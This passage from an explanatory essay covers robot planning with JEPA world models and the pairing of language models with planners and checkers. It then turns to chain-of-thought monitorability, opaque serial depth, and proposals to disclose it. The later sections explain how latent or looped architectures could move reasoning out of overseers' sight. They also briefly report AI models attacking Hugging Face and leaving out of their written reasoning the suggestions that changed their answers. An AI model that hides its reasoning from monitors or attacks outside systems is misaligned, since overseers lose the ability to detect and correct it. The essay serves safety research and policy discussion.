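1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photo into vectors z and z_g.
2. A search program draws 800 random candidates for the next actions a₁ to a_T.
3. For each candidate, the predictor P calculates the vector that would result.
4. The program computes the cost, which is the distance between that vector and the goal: ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁, where s is the current position of the hand.
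5. It keeps the best candidates, draws 800 new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
6. The robot carries out only the first action, and the whole process starts again with a new camera image.

In the timed tests, the program looked only one action ahead (T = 1) and took 16 seconds to plan each action. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action, even with only a tenth as many candidate actions.

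This loop doesn't add much depth. The 800 candidates in a round can run in parallel, so ten rounds through a 24-layer predictor take 240 sequential layers, not counting the encoding. An 80-layer language model uses the same number to write three tokens. The researchers also fixed the number of rounds in advance, so the system used the same amount of computation for easy and hard movements. A different version could search until the cost was low enough, but a reasoning model can also adjust its computation by writing more when a problem is hard.

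### Results on robots and in simulation

V-JEPA 2 always reached its target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup to a new place in 80% of trials and the box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements without searching, moved the cup to a new place in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. Each figure comes from 20 trials in two labs whose robots did not appear in the training data.

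For the placing tasks, however, the researchers divided the work into steps themselves. They supplied two intermediate photos as well as the final one, and the system switched between them on a fixed schedule. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Meta's next system received only the final photo. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. The largest succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The comparison model π0.5, which turns text instructions into movements, did better on the last task, succeeding in 53% of attempts, but it succeeded in only 5% at grasping and none at lifting. This comparison is rough because the models had different kinds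 of goal and training.

In simulation, Zholus and colleagues found that more training computation reliably improved the models' ability to reach around an obstacle only when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. Even then, smaller models got stuck on the wrong side.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. The top model plans toward the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the model below. The bottom model chooses the actual movements. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation used for planning.

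The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the exact pose of its legs. This helps because, in the bottom model's vectors, most places in the maze seem about equally far from a distant goal, so those distances can't guide the search. Using a higher level only to measure distance, without intermediate goals, raised success to at most 31%, so most of the improvement depended on dividing the route into stages.

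More levels did not always help. Adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%, and using three levels worked poorly for pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. On video of real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared the planned movements with recorded human-guided ones. They list controlling a physical robot as a next step.

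### From photos to language

These experiments show that a JEPA can plan simple movements toward a goal it has seen. They don't test whether one could write a program or solve a planning problem given in words. Both the V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA papers leave goals expressed in language to future work.

Applying the same loop to text would be difficult. With a goal photo, the search can measure how close it is to the desired state. Someone who wants a proof knows what conditions it must meet but not what it looks like, so they cannot encode it in advance. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that even on robots, a small distance between vectors can be misleading, because the vectors may leave out details that matter for the task.

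The robot search can also improve a plan gradually, because a slightly different movement usually has a slightly different result. But changing one character in a program can break it completely.

Researchers have used related training methods on text. Next-latent prediction, which taught transformers to solve star graphs, also trains a network to predict vectors. It barely improved results on general language tests. In 2025 Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero added a JEPA-style training objective to ordinary language models and reported higher accuracy on tasks such as turning descriptions into database queries. Those models still wrote their answers token by token, without a search over actions.

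### Proposing and checking

In the LLM-Modulo framework from Kambhampati's group, a language model proposes a plan and a set of checkers examines it, so the framework doesn't rely on the model to judge its own plans. If a checker finds a fault, such as an action whose preconditions don't hold, a controlling program adds a description of the fault to the prompt and has the model generate a new plan. The loop ends when a plan passes every check or the attempts run out.

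This works because checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. A validator only has to go through the actions once, even if finding them requires searching an enormous number of combinations. If the checkers are correct and complete, every plan that passes is valid, but the model may never propose a valid plan.

In the group's experiments, GPT-4 solved 82% of 50 Blocksworld problems when given up to 15 rounds of feedback from the validator VAL, compared with about a third in single attempts. When the problems used misleading names, it solved only 10% even with feedback. Feedback helped much more when the model's proposals were already close to a valid plan.

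### Translating the problem for a planner

A language model can also translate a request into PDDL and have a classical planner search for a plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process. A language model lists the objects, goals and constraints in the request, writes them in PDDL and runs a planner. It then uses the error messages to choose among specialized prompts, such as one for repairing syntax, and revises the translation up to four times. Finally, it translates the plan into ordinary language.

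The first version of the paper dates from December 2025, and a later one added GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash. The first four tasks below come from PlanBench and the others from Natural Plan, a Google test of everyday scheduling.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | With planner | Gemini-3-flash alone | With planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
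| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised Logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved three of the four PlanBench tasks completely. Without it, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% across the four, which is suspiciously low because GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% by itself. GPT-5.4 may have answered without reasoning first. If so, the planner mostly made up for the lack of a chain of thought that the model could have written itself.

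The small differences on the scheduling tasks mean little, because GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and grading the same answers again changed some scores by up to 12 points. The trip-planning scores also depend on how a model counts travel days. The reference answers count a travel day as time spent in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city of departure.

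Having a model translate problems into PDDL for a planner can also lower its accuracy. On Sokoban corridors 90 to 100 squares long, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the planner, and Gemini-3-flash dropped from 76% to 68%. Pushing one box along a corridor is trivial for a classical planner, so the errors almost certainly came from the translation. A planner guarantees only that its plan solves the problem described in the PDDL, so if that description leaves out a wall or a customer's deadline, the plan can be useless even though it is formally correct.

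### An old planning method in a prompt

Language models may get some of the benefit of classical planning without a separate planning program. In October 2026 Li and Kingsford tested means-ends analysis, a method that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed for one of the earliest AI programs. The method is to find a difference between the current state and the goal, then find an action that would reduce it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

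The test used 189 liquid-mixing problems. In a simple one, three vessels each hold a different liquid, and a fourth must end up with five liters containing 40%, 40% and 20% of them. A planner cannot list every possible action because it could pour any amount, but it can calculate that it needs two liters each of the first two liquids and one liter of the third. The prompt instructed the models to work out each amount by algebra before pouring and to write down the contents of every vessel afterward.

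| Model | Ordinary written steps | Means-ends analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3% | 78.5% |

Claude improved most on problems where the liquids had to pass through intermediate vessels, from 33% to 87%. The method used about two to four times as many tokens, but the extra tokens don't explain the whole gain. Even with three attempts using ordinary written steps, Claude solved only 87% of all the problems at least once.

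Li and Kingsford switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results don't show whether a reasoning model would benefit from the prompt. A standard linear-programming solver would also do better on most of these problems. It can calculate the amounts directly in 136 of the 189, and they used one to make sure those problems had solutions.

### Are the tools still necessary?

Gemini-3-flash gained nothing overall from the planner on PlanBench, and the best models now rival classical planners on much larger problems. Translating a problem for a planner just to get a valid plan is therefore becoming less useful, at least when the problem fits easily into a prompt.

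Checking is likely to remain useful for longer. Even a model that is right 97% of the time returns some wrong plans, and a validator can catch them with very little computation if someone has described the problem correctly. Even the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 relied on proof checkers.

Programs also still take far less computation for long calculations such as repeated hashing, which a model can code in a few lines instead of writing out every round. Katz and colleagues similarly recommend having the model write a planner once for a whole class of problems. The program can then solve new cases without further calls to the model, whereas the PDDL system needs several calls for each problem. However, a program that works on the test cases may fail on others, and using a program doesn't make a hard search problem easy.

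Many goals have no exact test. A program can check that the flights on a holiday connect and that the total cost stays within a budget, but not that the trip will be relaxing. LLM-Modulo lets language models check such requirements, but their judgments can be wrong, so the guarantee covers only the flights and the budget.

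## What would be lost if models stopped writing their reasoning down?

A proof checker can verify a model's answer, but people have to read the model's chain of thought to learn how it got there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety because developers can check the written steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

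People can learn about a model's reasoning from what it writes partly because each forward pass has a fixed depth. If a task takes more serial steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down some intermediate results, where people can read them. A model with an architecture that removes this limit would no longer need to write them down.

Reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

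### Counting the steps that nobody can read

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest serial computation it can do between two points that people can read. They count elementary operations rather than layers, because researchers can disagree about what counts as a layer.

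They allow two kinds. One combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, and the other applies a function to a single number. As with Boolean circuits, the depth of a calculation f is then

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path through C)

The circuit's size may grow only as a polynomial in the number of parameters, so it cannot simply store every answer.

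The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden units then replace any negative result with zero.

| Part of the network | Steps in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), replace negatives (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four products (2), replace negatives (1) | 4 |
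| Output | multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |

The network performs 47 operations, but its total depth is 9 because the longest chain of dependent operations has nine steps. Adding four numbers takes two steps because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

To measure a language model's opaque serial depth, one also has to mark the points where its computation can be read. In an ordinary transformer these points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass.

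### Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

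The largest model accepts about 128,000 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of that rounds up to 17, which gives 11,322 + 20 × 17 = 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps, because only 10 of the model's 62 layers attend to the whole text. The rest attend to a window of recent tokens.

Most of the 11,662 steps Gemma computes before it writes a word are bookkeeping rather than reasoning. In the 1B model, a layer with a limited window has a depth of 169 steps, and 68 of them come from four normalizations that mainly rescale the vectors. Adding up the 1,152 numbers in a vector counts as another 11 steps each time.

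The figures are also only upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might do the same calculation. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found a bound of 1,954 for the 1B model, less than half of 4,490, partly by running more operations in parallel and letting each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. An automatic calculator from Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives a looser bound of 14,856 for the 27B model because it doesn't use some shortcuts that a person would find. Depths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

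Even then, a comparison can be misleading. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth. But their mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, which alone accounts for a large part of the gap, and they measured it on a text of 512 tokens.

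### Comparing architectures

Rough formulas are enough to distinguish the main designs. Here L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors and N the number of latent thoughts in a design like Coconut. The last column assumes 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096, a text of 65,536 tokens and 10,000 latent thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

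| Architecture | Opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,680 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 787,000 |
| Latent chain of thought | N × L × (log T + log D) | 16.8 million |
| Persistent unreadable memory | no limit set by L, T or D | – |

A recurrent network passes an unreadable state from each token to the next, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. A latent chain of thought is one long unread computation. A model with a persistent memory of vectors could read an old result, work on it further and store the new one, continuing this way across conversations.

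A written chain of 10,000 tokens takes as many passes through the layers as a latent chain of 10,000 thoughts, but people can read the written chain's output after every pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, which a chain of thought provides.

The formula for recurrent networks overstates the depth of some modern designs. Redwood Research points out that Mamba, a state-space model, normally updates its state one token at a time, but the same result can be computed largely in parallel. Its depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's.

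Looped transformers can fall anywhere in between. Running the full stack of layers k times multiplies the depth by k, so a few loops make far less difference than thousands of latent thoughts. The exception is a model that also passes unread results from token to token, as Ma's design could.

### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable to people, and there is no agreed definition of "readable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether people can use what appears at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is whether training pushed the model to imitate human writing there, with little pressure to do anything else. Reinforcement learning adds other pressure because it rewards a chain of thought for being useful. The researchers expect current chains to remain readable but warn that much more reinforcement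 learning could change that.

Redwood's rule is easier to apply before training begins. A token counts as readable if it got its meaning from pretraining on human text and developers have not redesigned the model to use it for another kind of data. When a model feeds back a blend of several candidate tokens instead of choosing one (a "superposition"), Brown-Cohen and colleagues still consider the blend readable, but Redwood does not. For a chain of 1,000 such steps, the choice of rule changes the depth by a factor of 1,000.

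Redwood's rule also counts a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training has turned it into gibberish. Redwood accepts this so that a company can work out the depth from its plans, but low depth therefore doesn't guarantee understandable text. Diffusion language models raise a related problem. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why.

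### Is written reasoning worth preserving?

The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written steps for serial reasoning. This preference would last until methods for interpreting a model's activations provide similar insight. Korbak and colleagues make a weaker recommendation, that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor the chain of thought.

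The Forum's advice is easy to accept when two designs perform equally well, but designs that are cheaper or better create pressure to change. Written steps are slow, and Kahn notes that loops can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the best models. Hashim adds that loops let a company get more performance out of a smaller model.

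Another objection is that the written reasoning is not reliable enough to justify giving up these gains. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, models usually left out the suggestion that had changed their answer, and Korbak and colleagues agree that reading the chain misses some misbehavior. But adopting a suggestion takes very little serial computation, so a model can do it within one pass. The argument from depth applies to long calculations and plans, which a model can't complete without writing something down. Unfaithful accounts of short computations are therefore weak evidence against that argument.

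A more serious difficulty is that models can do more within a pass even if its depth stays the same. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some changes of architecture. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also finds a strong correlation between prediction and unwritten reasoning, and calls on all leading laboratories to publish their figures.

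Keeping depth low therefore can't keep reasoning as visible as it is today indefinitely. It still limits what better training can achieve in one pass, and a latent chain of thought would remove that limit. How much reasoning fits within the limit is unknown. GPT-6 Astra can chain together far more facts than GPT-4 could, although OpenAI says it is at most twice as deep.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, and has called strengthening it a core goal of OpenAI's research. Pachocki also contributed to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, as Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its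 work* (2026).

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody can follow the models' reasoning. A few loops don't inevitably lead to thousands of latent thoughts, but outsiders can't tell how far a company has gone if it keeps its architecture secret.

### Disclosing depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies to report opaque serial depth regularly. The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would also disclose whether their AI agents exchange or store unreadable vectors.

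An outside evaluator would verify the reports but might not need to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. To make the figures comparable, a company could report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

The choice of reference model matters in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4. Redwood thinks OpenAI's best earlier models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

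The other two parts of the proposal cover more than depth. Companies would share their evidence about how well people can monitor their models, and outside experts would review it, perhaps every six months. Companies would also publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning, explaining how they weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood concedes that all this would reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies this disclosure.

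Redwood's document describes a flaw in its measure, which counts steps that can't carry out any substantial reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeatedly normalizes small tables of 16 numbers. These operations use no learned parameters, but they add 12,200 steps to the longest path. Redwood suggests companies could explain such exceptions case by case.

Even a rough measure of depth would be enough to detect a major change. By Redwood's count, no open model that writes its reasoning has a depth above 17,000, and at recent rates of growth, depth would double only every three or four years. Replacing written steps with 1,000 latent thoughts would multiply depth by 1,000 at once.

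Knowing a model's depth is not enough to tell whether its written steps are honest or useful to a reader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 paper, therefore proposes that developers publish four indicators based on the text itself. Two describe how natural and how faithful the text is, and two describe how well monitoring works. In the paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none disclosed all four.
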